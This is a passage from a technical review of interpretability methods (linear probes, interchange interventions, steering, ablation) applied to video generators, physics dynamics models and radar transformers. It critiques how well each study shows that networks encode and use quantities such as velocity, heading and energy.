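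After recalibration, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, close to the 0.98 that both reach in the original scenes. For Open-Sora, it fell from 0.84 in the original scenes to 0.30. Without recalibration, 26 of the 57 R² scores were negative, even though the median correlation with the true values was 0.90. When a can replaced the ball, for example, recalibration raised the R² of Wan's speed probe from −2.27 to 0.94. The changed camera was the hardest case, with an R² of 0.54 for speed on Wan.

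For Wan and CogVideoX, this is good evidence that the probe direction is not tied to one floor or one object. But it doesn't show where the information comes from, since a good readout of the latent might transfer too. Localisation also matters, because probes that average over all tokens kept working only when a can replaced the ball, the one change that did not alter the background, the camera or the number of objects.

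### Steering the rolling ball

To test whether the models use heading, Kneifl and colleagues fitted a probe to the unpooled activations. This gave a separate weight vector for every token position. During the first quarter of the denoising steps, they rotated each token's activation in one block about a quarter of the way towards its vector for rightward rolling. They did this for 52 random starting points from which the ball normally rolls left.

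With a push towards the right, the ball rolled right in 45% of the clips for Wan, 35% for CogVideoX and 31% for Open-Sora. When the prompt asked for rightward motion instead, the ball rolled right in 30%, 2% and 4% of the clips, respectively. Pushing towards the left never made the ball roll right, so the effect depends on the direction of the push.

The leftward push shows that the intervention also does some damage and clearly changes more than the heading. The ball should have rolled left, but the automatic tracker classified only 77%, 50% and 33% of the clips that way. It could not assign the others to either side, for instance because the object's track was unreliable. Still, random disruption would not reliably turn the ball to the right.

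The pooled probes predict heading with an R² of up to 0.99, but they do not steer the ball. Weak pushes along their directions have no effect, and stronger ones ruin the video before the ball turns. Kneifl and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The ball occupies only a few token positions, so averaging the separate vectors keeps about 3% of their squared size, and adding the average everywhere mostly shifts the background. The failure is therefore only weak evidence that the model does not use the heading information.

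The success does not carry over to the pooled directions either. The unpooled vectors are largest where right-rolling and left-rolling clips differ, along the ball's possible paths. The push may therefore work by indicating where the ball should appear rather than by changing a general code for heading. A sharper test would swap the pooled component only on the ball's own tokens. That would require tracking the ball during generation, while it is still emerging from noise, a problem Kneifl and colleagues leave open.

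### Removing what the input predicts

Another way to control for the input is to remove from the activations whatever a known input feature predicts, then probe the rest. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) does this for networks that predict molecular properties. Many of these properties depend partly on composition, meaning which elements a molecule contains and in what proportions, so a probe can score well without any information about how the atoms are arranged.

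Steier describes the composition of 2,000 small molecules with six numbers, the fractions of five elements and the number of atoms. Within each training fold, an OLS regression predicts the activations from these numbers, and a ridge probe then takes the residuals as input. For the energy gap between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty electron orbitals, composition alone gives an R² of 0.39. The residuals of ten networks add between 0.08 and 0.53.

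As a check, Steier tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone, from the residuals. Ridge scored about −0.003 on every network. Boosted trees, a flexible method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, scored 0.68 to 0.95 on the same residuals.

A toy example shows the difference. Suppose molecules have 0, 1 or 3 oxygen atoms equally often, and one activation coordinate holds the square of that number: 0, 1 or 9. Fitting a line to predict the coordinate from the number of atoms, then subtracting the predictions, leaves residuals of 0.86, −1.29 and 0.43. These are uncorrelated with the number of atoms, so a linear probe scores 0. But each number leaves a different residual, so a tree identifies the number perfectly.

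Steier regards the trees' scores as inflated and recommends linear probes for residuals. That is reasonable if the question is what a linear probe can recover after composition is removed linearly. But the ridge score of 0 is almost guaranteed, because average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element fractions that the regression removed. The trees' scores correctly reflect composition information that is still in the residuals. A ridge probe for a property that depends nonlinearly on composition may also benefit from this information, and Steier acknowledges that such effects would count as geometry.

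The same doubt applies to the network ANI-2x. Ridge predicts the energy gap from ANI-2x's residual with a score of 0.33, while a small neural network scores 0.78. Steier attributes the difference to geometry stored nonlinearly. But trees predict average atomic mass from the same residual with a score of 0.93, so some of the small network's advantage may come from composition.

Comparing molecules with the same formula avoids the problem, because any function of composition has the same value for both. Steier took 38,784 such pairs and trained linear classifiers to pick the molecule with the larger gap in each. The classifiers were right 67% to 95% of the time using the residuals (88% for ANI-2x), compared with 52.5% using the part that composition predicts. Ghorbani applies the same idea to generated motions by comparing samples from the same prompt at the same frame.

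### Choosing an input baseline

An input baseline is convincing only if a better readout of the input would not have closed the gap. The cases above suggest the following procedure:

1. Include everything the network received, such as the noised latent, the conditioning image and any prompt. If the analyst chose the tokens from the object's true position, probe those positions alone as well.
2. Match the tokens, pooling, training clips and search for λ, as for an untrained baseline. Then repeat the input probe with the time axis and a coarse spatial grid kept.
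3. Repeat both probes with fewer clips to see whether the margin depends on the amount of data.
4. Add at least one readout that is nonlinear in the input, tuned as carefully as the probe on the activations. It can be a fixed transform, such as the absolute change between frames, or a small neural network. An untrained copy of the generator also provides nonlinear features of the whole input.
5. Plant a weak artificial signal to find out how small a difference the comparison can detect.
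6. Where possible, compare cases that share the obvious confounder, such as the same prompt, scene or chemical formula. For quantities that depend on motion, also test clips with disturbed timing, as *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) does for linear, neural and attention-based probes.

If a linear probe on the activations predicts the observable better than every tested readout of the input, the network has made the observable easier to decode than those readouts could. If a nonlinear readout of the input predicts it equally well, the activation probe's advantage over a linear probe on the input still measures how much the layers help a linear probe.

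## Energy in learned dynamics models: predictable but apparently unused

Learned dynamics models take the state of a physical system, such as the pressure and velocity throughout a fluid, and predict its state a moment later. Their outputs are physical numbers, so researchers can measure the effect of an interchange without tracking a ball through a generated video. Researchers often probe these models for energy because it summarises a whole state in one number and stays constant when there is no friction.

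### The case for fixed linear probes

Researchers sometimes test what a network has learned about physics by fine-tuning it to predict the quantity of interest. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this can overwrite what the network had learned, and that a linear probe on the frozen network measures it better. They fit a ridge probe with λ = 1 to predict an observable one time step ahead, use the same probe weights at every step, and score the probe on simulations whose parameters lie outside the training range.

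They tried this on four networks trained only to predict the next state of a simulated fluid. Two are U-Nets, which compress the grid in stages and then expand it, and two are Fourier networks (FNO and TFNO), which work on the fluid's spatial frequencies. The probe predicts the total internal energy by applying the same weights at every grid cell and summing the results. The table gives each network's prediction error and the probe's average percentage error for two fluids, a turbulent layer of cooling gas and the outer envelope of a red supergiant star.

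| Network | Gas layer: network error | Gas layer: probe error | Supergiant: network error | Supergiant: probe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNetConvNext | 0.20 | 36.9% | 0.02 | 18.2% |
| Classic U-Net | 0.26 | 42.3% | 0.09 | 25.6% |
| FNO | 0.49 | 76.0% | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| TFNO | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.04 | 92.5% |

On the gas layer, energy is easier to read from the networks that predict the fluid better, and the best probe's estimates have a correlation of 0.83 with the true energy. On a simulated supernova, all four networks predicted poorly, and no probe's correlation was much above 0.2. Internò and colleagues conclude that physical quantities become linearly readable when prediction error is low. The supergiant results fit this conclusion less well, because the classic U-Net predicts that fluid worse than the Fourier networks do, yet its probe error is less than a third of theirs. Internò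 and colleagues probed the U-Nets at the bottleneck and the Fourier networks at the last spectral block, so the architecture or the choice of layer may matter more than accuracy for the supergiant.

They also probed a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million orbits, for the gravitational force on a planet. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force on 50 unseen test sets. When they fine-tuned the whole network to output the force, its output had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true force. Fine-tuning had weakened the encoding of speed and radius, but not of mass, in the neurons it modified most.

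However, the fine-tuning data contained a single star mass, while the original training data covered many, so the narrow data may have caused much of the poor result. On the gas layer, full fine-tuning reached a correlation of 0.81, close to the probe's 0.83. The 0.91 for orbits is probably also a little high, because Internò and colleagues chose the layer by its score on the same 50 test sets.

### What the fluid and orbit scores leave open

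Internò and colleagues looked for short formulas that reproduce the probe's predictions. For the gas layer, they found that energy density is about 1.48 times pressure, close to the correct factor of 1.5. But pressure is one of the network's inputs, so a cell-by-cell probe on the input could obtain the current energy exactly by learning a single weight of 1.5 on pressure.

The paper's input baseline scores just 0.32 because it is a different kind of probe, with a separate weight for each of the 65,536 input values and only nine simulations to learn them from. With the same kind of probe on both, energy would probably be harder to read from the activations than from the input.

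The formulas for orbits are less convincing. Internò and colleagues list three for the probe, and in two of them the force grows with distance over ordinary ranges. The one they select contains the correct inverse-square term plus nested sine functions.

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect linear readability. Let Δs be the change in an observable over one step, a the activation and x the state. They derive a bound of the form

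E[(w·a − Δs)²] ≤ C₁ε + C₂K² Var(x) + a small term for the step length

Here ε is the network's prediction error, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and K bounds how quickly the observable's gradient changes from state to state. Over a short step, Δs is roughly the gradient times the change in state. If the network's decoder is nearly linear, a weighted sum of activations gives the change in state, and multiplying that sum by the average gradient estimates Δs. The K term accounts for the error from using one average gradient everywhere.

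The bound applies to the change in an observable, but the experiments probe its value. This difference matters for conserved quantities such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum. That energy never changes, so a probe with all its weights at zero predicts the change perfectly, even if the activations contain no information about energy.

The study has no untrained baseline, although Internò and Klindt used such baselines for image encoders in their work with Kutluozen. It also has no interventions, so it can't show whether the networks use energy.

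### Interchanges along the energy direction

Liao and Cao tested this in *The Objective Decides*. They trained small networks on simple physical systems and ran the following procedure on each:

1. Fit a ridge probe for the conserved quantity to the standardised activations, with five-fold cross-validation, at the layer where it scores best.
2. Draw many pairs of base and source states independently, and perform the interchange along the probe direction.
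3. For each pair, record the source's energy minus the base's, and the change that the interchange causes in some readout of the network.
4. Compute τ, the correlation between these two differences over all pairs.

A τ of 1 means the readout moves in exact proportion to the energy difference, and a τ of 0 means the two have no linear relation. The two controls used the same procedure, one with a probe fitted to shuffled energies and the other with a random direction of matched length. Both should give a τ of roughly 0.

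They used two readouts. The next-state readout is one coordinate of the network's own prediction. The energy readout is a small extra network, or head, trained to output the conserved quantity from the frozen activations.

| System | Conserved quantity | R² | τ, next-state readout | τ, energy readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit (coil and capacitor) | energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
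| Particle pulled towards a centre | angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Wave on 32 grid points | energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Two-body orbit | energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Poseidon-B (fluid flow) | kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

For the pendulum, a stricter estimate also puts the next-state τ at −0.01, with a 95% interval of −0.019 to 0.001. For recurrent networks and transformers, which receive a window of past states, τ was 0.02. Liao and Cao conclude that the networks contain the energy but do not use it to predict, and that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity it contains.

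The wave may not belong on this list, because Liao and Cao also report that a probe decodes energy from the wave network trained on next states at an R² of only 0.13, and that the 0.99 comes from a network trained to output energy. A τ of 0 is unsurprising if the direction barely predicts energy.

### Why the next state does not require energy

The conclusion is plausible for a simple reason. A pendulum's state consists of its angle θ and angular velocity ω, and its motion follows

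dθ/dt = ω, dω/dt = −g sin θ

where g sets the strength of gravity. With θ = 0.5, ω = 1 and g = 9.8, a step of 0.02 seconds takes the angle to about 0.52 and the velocity to about 0.91. Nobody has to calculate the energy, ½ω² − g cos θ, to obtain these numbers. Energy is a function of θ and ω, so a network that already has both gains no information from it. The same holds for any conserved quantity if the network receives the full state. Liao and Cao make this argument themselves, and describe next-state prediction as the worst case for finding a conserved quantity in use.

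They also forced a pendulum network to pass everything through two units. A linear probe on those units decoded energy with an R² of about 0.003. The units stored the state, which determines the energy exactly, but energy depends on the square of the velocity and the cosine of the angle, so no weighted sum of the two units reproduces it. In a wider network, random features of the state can be enough for a linear probe to decode energy, so one would expect a high R² whether or not the network uses energy.

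A network could use energy even if it does not need it, so evidence that it does not use energy has to come from τ.

### How large τ could have been

If we replace the whole activation instead of its component along one direction, the network outputs its prediction for the source, so the readout g changes by g(source) − g(base). Since the pairs are independent, τ then equals the correlation between energy and g across states. No other interchange transfers more of the source, so this value is a natural ceiling for judging the others.

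For the pendulum, the ceiling is probably about 0. If the base hangs at rest and two sources pass through the lowest point at velocities of 2 and −2, both sources have 2 units more energy than the base. A full replacement raises the predicted velocity by about 2 for the first source and lowers it by about 2 for the second. If the pendulum swings left as often as right, these effects cancel over the dataset, and neither the predicted angle nor the predicted velocity correlates with energy. τ would therefore be near 0 even for a network that computed its prediction entirely from energy and the direction of swing.

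Whether this applies depends on the readout. Liao and Cao describe it as the prediction projected onto the "invariant-sensitive output coordinate", which may not be a plain angle or velocity. But they explain the null results by saying that energy has almost no linear relation to the output over the data. If so, the ceiling is near 0 too, and we can't tell from a τ of −0.01 whether the network uses energy. Using the covariance direction wouldn't help, since its average effect on a linear output also depends on the correlation between energy and that output.

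Their controls do not address this. Shuffled labels and random directions show what τ looks like when an intervention should do nothing, but the controls do not include a full replacement, which would show how large τ can get. One robustness check may come close to this unintentionally. They replaced up to 16 dimensions of the pendulum network's activations, and the effect was still no larger than for random directions. The pendulum network in another of their tests had 16 hidden units. If this one did too, the check replaced a whole layer, and its null result would mean that the measure cannot detect even a complete change of state.

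An easy remedy is to use the energy of the predicted next state as the readout, calculated as ½ω² − g cos θ from the predicted θ and ω. Because energy is conserved and the network predicts accurately, a full replacement would move this readout to the source's energy, so the ceiling would be close to 1. An interchange along the probe direction could then score anywhere between 0 and 1, and a score near 0 would be evidence that the network does not use that direction.

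### The energy readout and the training objective

The energy readout has the opposite problem, because it should give a high τ almost regardless of what the network does. If the head is linear and has the same weights w as the probe, the interchange changes the head's output by exactly the difference between the probe's predicted energies for source and base. τ is then the correlation between predicted and true energy differences, which is about √R², so it only restates the probe's score.

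Liao and Cao's heads are small trained networks rather than copies of the probe, so τ can be lower. But the head uses energy because they trained it to, and adding the head doesn't change the frozen network's computation. For Poseidon-B, the values 0.06 and 0.85 are for two outputs computed from the same activations, so the objective that trained the network was the same for both.

To show that the training objective determines whether a network uses energy, one would train the same architecture on each objective and apply the same readout to both. Liao and Cao trained some small networks to output energy directly, but the output of such a network depends on energy almost by definition. It is more informative that training on energy instead of next states raised the R² for the wave from 0.13 to 0.99, which is evidence that the objective affects what a linear probe can read.

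The heads also show how far τ can understate use. Liao and Cao varied the width of the pendulum network from 4 to 64 units. From 8 units upwards, R² stayed at 0.97 or 0.98, but τ for the energy head rose to 0.70 at 16 units and then fell to 0.19 at 64. The 64-unit head must depend on energy, since it outputs energy. They attribute the fall to redundancy, because the wider network represents energy along many directions and the interchange changes only one. They therefore treat their positive values of τ as lower bounds. The same caution should apply to the values near 0, which they interpret as an absence of use.

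### Quantities that are linear in the output

According to Liao and Cao, whether next-state prediction gives a τ of 0 depends on the algebraic relation between the conserved quantity and the output. For example, the total momentum of two balls on a spring is a weighted sum of their velocities, which the network has to output. An interchange along the momentum direction therefore changes the prediction strongly. Liao and Cao set such cases aside as confounded because the output changes for algebraic reasons.

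To test the rule, they kept the same momentum P and trained a head to output asinh(P), which rises with P but more slowly at large values. τ was −1.02 for the next state and 0.60 for the head. They call this change of sign their cleanest control because only the algebra of the output changed.

That was not the only change, though. The next-state readout is part of a predicted state, while the head outputs an increasing function of momentum alone, so we would expect its τ to be positive. A head trained to output P itself would be a better comparison, because it should count as confounded under the rule, but its τ would probably also be positive.

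The value of −1.02 is also impossible, since a correlation cannot go below −1, and elsewhere Liao and Cao give −0.69 for what appears to be the same case. The negative sign is odd too, because a source with more momentum should raise the predicted velocities if the network simply passes momentum on to them.

Under this rule, a network that used energy to predict the next state would be hard to recognise with the next-state test. Liao and Cao discount a large τ if the quantity is linear in the output, and τ is near 0 whatever the network does if the quantity has no linear relation to the output.

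### Fluid flow in Poseidon-B and Walrus

Poseidon-B is a 158-million-parameter network that other researchers pretrained on simulated flows. It predicts from a single snapshot of density, velocity and pressure (*PDE foundation models are skillful AI weather emulators for the Martian atmosphere*, 2026), so kinetic energy is a fixed function of its input. Liao and Cao stress that they tested it on 512 "real" trajectories, meaning simulator output rather than artificial velocity fields. The trajectories come from NS-Sines, which *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026) lists among Poseidon's pretraining data, so the test covers a kind of flow included in its pretraining.

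Reversing every velocity in a flow doesn't change its kinetic energy. So if the dataset contains each flow and its reverse equally often, no weighted sum of predicted velocities correlates with kinetic energy.

A further difficulty is that Liao and Cao intervened at the bottleneck of Poseidon, a U-Net-like network with direct connections that carry information from the encoder to the decoder around the bottleneck. They also probed the bottleneck for the total horizontal velocity, which the network has to get right in its output. The probe's R² was 0.998, but τ was only 0.06. They attribute the low τ to the many nonlinear layers between the bottleneck and the output. The direct connections could also explain it, because if they carry the velocity, even replacing the entire bottleneck might not change the velocity in the output much. At a decoder layer closer to the output, τ rose to 0.36 for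 the total velocity and stayed at −0.04 for kinetic energy.

Directions in a similar network can have large effects on the flow it predicts. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (*Physics Steering*, 2025) studied Walrus, a transformer that predicts the next state of many physical systems from a sequence of past states. They averaged its activations over flows with vortices and over smooth flows, and took the difference as a direction. Adding this direction during prediction created vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed them. Directions for diffusion and for the speed of the simulation worked similarly.

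This is consistent with the argument about redundancy. One snapshot does not determine how strongly a fluid diffuses or how much time passes between frames, so a good predictor has to infer both from the sequence and use them. Vortices, however, are visible in the state itself. Fear and colleagues intervened in the last block before the decoder, and they ask whether the network simulates a vortex or merely changes the picture to look like one.

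### Twelve models that share an R² of 1

Liao and Cao's most practical claim is that the interchange test predicts failures that a probe misses. They took twelve models of a task that a model can solve either through a conserved quantity or through a shortcut, a feature that happens to give the right answer on the training data. A linear probe decoded the conserved quantity with an R² of 1.00 in all twelve. For each model they computed the gap, τ for the energy-type readout minus τ for the next-state readout.

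Six of the twelve models had an average gap of −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14 on data where the shortcut no longer worked. The other six had an average gap of 0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. The correlation between gap and accuracy across all twelve was 0.97.

This is good evidence that a high R² on familiar data does not guarantee a reliable model, since six models with perfect scores failed. The correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence that the gap is predictive, because the two groups are so far apart that the correlation would be close to 1 even if the gap predicted nothing within either group. The results from the twelve models support the narrower claim that, on a task built to contain a shortcut, the gap separates models that rely on it from models that do not. Liao and Cao acknowledge that they have not yet tested the gap on the end task of a large model.

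### A pendulum seen only on video

The redundancy argument assumes that the network receives the full state. A single video frame of a pendulum shows its angle but not its velocity, so a network that receives video has to carry over information from earlier frames. Energy could help, because the angle and energy together determine the pendulum's speed, though not its direction.

In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained DreamerV3, a network that learns to predict video, on a frictionless pendulum. Bao then searched for a conserved quantity without using the true energy as a label. The search covered polynomials in 12 principal components of the activations and favoured those that varied little within a trajectory compared with their variation across the dataset. In three trained networks, the quantity found this way correlated with energy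 at 0.967 to 0.975. In three networks trained on a pendulum with friction, which has no conserved quantity, the correlation was at most 0.09.

Six untrained networks gave correlations between 0.17 and 0.91, so training made the result much more consistent.

Bao then let the trained networks predict 50 steps ahead without any new frames. The conserved quantity C drifted, and Bao corrected it at every step by moving the activations z back towards the starting value C₀:

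z ← z − α (C(z) − C₀) ∇C / ‖∇C‖²

where α sets the strength of the correction. At the strongest setting, this reduced the prediction error by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three networks. Holding random polynomials constant in the same way usually made matters worse, with a median increase of 54%. In one network, however, 3 of 20 random polynomials helped more than the learned quantity did, and the best of them cut the error by 22%. Bao also fitted C on the same trajectories that measured the improvement.

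The result shows that errors in energy occur together with errors in the predicted video. It is not evidence that the network uses energy to make predictions, because the correction changes the angle and velocity that the activations encode, and a more accurate state improves the prediction by itself. The drift also fits the redundancy argument. A network that computes each step from the current state does not need to keep energy constant, so small errors in the state can add up until the energy is wrong.

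## Velocity in radar and video models: where it is readable and where it matters

Researchers often probe every layer or component of a network and assume that the one with the highest R² is where the network handles the observable. Checking this requires measuring how much the output depends on each component. For velocity, the component with the highest R² is often not the one the output depends on most, although the tests of dependence have their own weaknesses.

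### A radar model and the Doppler law

A radar detects motion through the Doppler effect, a shift in the frequency of the returning wave. The shift is twice the radial velocity (the speed towards or away from the radar) divided by the wavelength. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) examines a small transformer that predicts a radar's frequency spectrum from the positions of 53 markers on a walking person's body over 256 frames. The training data contain no velocities, so the network has to derive the motion from the positions.

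The network first combines the markers and then the frames. These two stages have 18 components in total. Each stage has eight attention heads, which pass information between markers or between frames, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes the result.

To test whether the network follows the Doppler law, Chen and colleagues multiplied the radial part of every marker's motion by a factor α between −1.16 and 1.16, the range the radar can resolve, and ran the network on the altered recording. Under the Doppler law, this should also multiply the spectrum's power-weighted average frequency by α. For each α, they regressed the new average frequency on the original one across the test recordings, which should give a slope of α. The network's R² for these slopes was 0.988.

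They then measured each component's contribution by combining stored activations from the original and altered recordings:

- For sufficiency, one component takes its activation from the altered recording and all the others keep theirs from the original. The sufficiency loss is the amount by which the score falls below 0.988. It is small if the component alone can produce the right response.
- For necessity, one component keeps its original activation and all the others take theirs from the altered recording. The necessity loss is again the fall in the score. It is large if the response depends on that component.

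If the output does not respond, every slope is 1. With evenly spaced factors, the score is then about −2.2 and the loss about 3.2, which gives a scale for both measures.

### The component with the best probe

Chen and colleagues fitted ridge probes with λ = 1 to predict each marker's radial velocity from each component's activations. They used recordings of random walks that the network had not seen in training.

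| Component | R² | Sufficiency loss | Necessity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal head 2 | 0.213 | 4.55 | 0.126 |
| Temporal head 6 | 0.152 | 3.00 | 0.251 |
| Temporal head 7 | 0.066 | 3.31 | 0.264 |
| Temporal MLP | 0.556 | 1.30 | 0.202 |
| Spatial MLP | 0.0005 | 3.65 | 0.123 |
| Circuit of nine components | 0.770 | 0.09 | 3.50 |
| The other nine components | 0.347 | 3.50 | 0.09 |

The temporal MLP has the highest R² of any single component and is also the most sufficient. Heads 6 and 7 have larger necessity losses than the temporal MLP, even though head 7's R² is only 0.066. The spatial MLP is about as necessary as head 2, although the probe recovers almost nothing from it.

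R² is still some guide to necessity, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across the eight temporal heads. But head 2 has the highest R², and it was not among the first components chosen when Chen and colleagues built circuits by repeatedly adding the component that most improved sufficiency. The smallest circuit consisted of the temporal MLP and heads 6 and 7, and head 2 entered only at the strictest threshold.

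The difference between the necessity losses of head 7 (0.264) and the MLP (0.202) is small. Because the score squares the deviations, a component that carries a share p of the response should have a loss of about 3.2p². The two losses correspond to shares of about 29% and 25%.

The test probably understates the heads' role, though. While it holds head 7 at its original activation, the temporal MLP keeps its stored activation from the altered recording, which already includes head 7's effect. The necessity loss therefore measures only what head 7 contributes without going through the MLP. The MLP gets its velocity information from the attention heads. When Chen and colleagues replaced the attention output with its average, the MLP's R² fell to 0.0004.

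The probe scores are not perfectly comparable either. A temporal head has 32 coordinates and the temporal MLP has 256, so the MLP's probe has more inputs to predict from. The probes also predict the velocity of single markers, whereas the Doppler score depends on a weighted average over the body. A probe for that average might rank the components differently.

### Why a necessary head can be hard to read

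Velocity is a difference between positions at two times. Head 6 attends mostly to the earliest frames and head 7 mostly to the latest, so each may supply one of the two positions. Suppose one head encodes the walker's distance at the start, which has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and another encodes the distance at the end. If the displacement varies independently of the starting distance, with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, a probe for displacement scores 0 on the first head, about 0.06 on the second and 1 on both together.

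The measurements fit this explanation. The attention heads in the nine-component circuit jointly reach an R² of 0.761, though no single head exceeds 0.213. Passing the altered motion through head 7 alone is no better than no response at all, and passing it through head 2 alone is worse, as one would expect from changing only one term of a subtraction.

Chen and colleagues also tested two parts of each head separately: the attention pattern, which sets how much weight the head gives each frame, and the values, which are the information it copies from those frames. With only the patterns taken from the altered recording, the circuit's heads had a sufficiency loss of 0.35, compared with 1.31 with only the values. The response to a change in speed therefore comes mainly from which frames the heads compare. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network compares nearby frames for fast motion and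 more distant ones for slow motion. A probe on the heads' outputs could not have revealed this, because the output mixes the pattern with the values.

### Speed, acceleration and direction in video encoders

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph and colleagues probed every layer of two families of video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Both learn by filling in hidden parts of videos. V-JEPA 2 predicts its own internal description of the hidden parts, while VideoMAE-v2 predicts their pixels. Each test clip shows a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds.

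In V-JEPA 2, speed is readable from the earliest layers, but direction becomes readable only about a third of the way through the network. In the large version, which has 24 layers, direction probes on single image patches improve abruptly between layers 7 and 8. Before that point, each patch holds only part of the information about direction. After it, a probe trained on one half of the picture also works on the other half. The model's ability to tell possible from impossible events appears at about the same depth, peaks in the middle layers and declines towards the output.

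The size of the acceleration is also readable early, and Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not derive acceleration from velocity. Their clips can't support this conclusion, because every accelerating ball starts at rest and accelerates steadily for 0.67 seconds. Its average speed in metres per second is therefore always a third of its acceleration, and a probe that reads average speed would predict acceleration just as well. Varying the starting speeds would separate average speed from acceleration.

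The direction of motion is encoded across many dimensions. Individual units respond most strongly to particular directions, and their preferred directions cover the full circle. The researchers repeatedly fitted a probe and removed the dimensions it used. Direction became hardly readable only after they had removed about 40 to 50 dimensions at a third of the network's depth, and up to 80 near the output.

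Of the two kinds of intervention tested, the first blocked attention between nearby tokens in the layers where direction emerges. ImageNet is a standard test of recognising objects in still pictures.

| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible (accuracy) | ImageNet (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

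Local attention matters for both motion tasks and hardly at all for recognising objects, but blocking it affects the two motion tasks differently. Blocking nearby time steps leaves direction readable at 0.83 but reduces accuracy at judging whether an event is possible almost to chance (50%). Blocking nearby patches and time steps together makes direction nearly unreadable, while accuracy on possibility stays at 62%. A layer can therefore have highly readable direction and still lack what a probe needs to detect an impossible event.

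Joseph and colleagues also compared the probes' weights for the two tasks and found no more overlap than between random subspaces. They take this as evidence that the network does not reuse direction to judge possibility. This evidence is weak, because even two probes for the same observable can have nearly perpendicular weights, as the first section showed.

The second intervention edited the activations so that probes would output a chosen direction. An edit based on one probe left an average error of more than 80 degrees, close to the error with no edit. Using all the probes reduced the error to less than half a degree, but this was nearly guaranteed, because the edit solves for an activation at which those same probes output the chosen direction. A separate probe trained on other clips provided a better check. Its error relative to the chosen direction fell from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees with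 20 steering probes, and stayed above 50 degrees with five or fewer.

All these outcomes are probe scores. They are good evidence that the model stores direction redundantly, but they don't establish that its predictions depend on direction. Steering rolling balls with full-resolution probes was a stronger test of that dependence because it changed the generated video.

### Depth of readability and depth of damage

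In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati and colleagues compared how well physical plausibility can be read from each block of three video generators with the effect of damaging that block. Their linear classifiers worked best in block 22 of Wan, block 21 of CogVideoX and block 17 of LTX. To find out which blocks matter for the output, they generated a video while adding random noise to one block's activations at every denoising step. They then ran the generator in reverse on that video and used the classifiers to measure how much less plausible it had become.

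Noise did the most damage in the first nine blocks of Wan, especially around blocks 3 to 5, and in the first few blocks of CogVideoX. LTX was more sensitive in its early and late blocks than in its middle ones. Esmati and colleagues infer that physical structure forms early in the network and is most readable later.

However, noise added to an early block passes through every later block, so it can do more damage even if the early block has nothing to do with physics. A comparison with a non-physical quality such as sharpness or colour would have shown whether the noise affects physics more. The score also comes from a classifier trained on undamaged videos, which may rate other kinds of corruption as implausible. The experiment is sound evidence that the most readable blocks are not the most sensitive to noise, but weaker evidence about where the generator computes physics.

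The same probes read a ball's launch velocity with R² = 0.88 in Wan and at least 0.99 in the other two generators. The noise experiment did not measure velocity, so it is still untested whether the generators use the velocity these probes read.

Jiang reports a similar mismatch for networks that track how deeply brackets nest in a sequence. In Pythia, a 12-layer language model, the probe is most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction lowers accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 percentage points. In the 24-layer model Mamba, the probe peaks at layer 23, where deletion lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, compared with 46 points at layer 19. The nesting depth may still be readable at layer 23 along other directions, so the small drop there does not show that Mamba doesn't need it at that layer.

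### Refitting the probe after a deletion

In Jiang's refitting test, described in the first section, a single deletion rarely removed the observable. The experiments used five kinds of small network on three tasks: tracking whether a count is odd or even, composing permutations, and tracking bracket depth. After one deletion, a refitted probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 trained networks.

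Jiang then deleted one probe direction after another until no probe did better than chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. The results showed that the earlier near-zero effects had been misleading. On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, a single deletion had removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance, but repeated deletion removed 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network type. Deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 4%.

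On the bracket task, deleting 100 random dimensions is already destructive, so Jiang compares probe directions with random ones at 32 dimensions. For the transformer, deleting 32 probe directions removed 83% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting 32 random ones removed 4%.

A large drop in task accuracy still does not prove that the network needed the observable. In an LSTM, a recurrent network, trained on the odd-or-even task, a new probe could still read the answer with 86% accuracy after 100 deletions, yet the network had lost 97% of its accuracy above chance. The network needed something in the deleted directions, but most of the information about the answer remained elsewhere. The clearest null result came from a Mamba network on the same task, which still solved it after 23 deletions had brought the probe to 51%, practically chance. This is evidence that the network did not need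 a linearly readable answer at that layer.

How much a new probe recovers also depends on which direction the analyst deletes. In example B of the small examples, the activations are (q + e, q) and the output is the first coordinate. Deleting the OLS direction (0, 1) does not change the output and leaves q + e, from which a new probe predicts q with an R² of 0.5. With a penalty of m = 1, the probe points along (1, 2), and a new probe trained after deleting that direction has an R² of 0.2. Deleting the covariance direction (1, 1) leaves only noise, so a new probe has an R² of 0.

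The last result is general. If v is the covariance direction, then c = (v·c)v, and the covariances that remain after deleting v are

c − (v·c)v = 0

No linear probe can then predict the observable on the data that define c. Deleting one direction is therefore enough for a single number, and deleting two is enough for the sine and cosine of a direction of motion. Joseph and colleagues removed 40 to 50 directions, partly because of how they chose them. That count measures how many successive probes can still detect the observable, which may differ from the number of dimensions the network uses.

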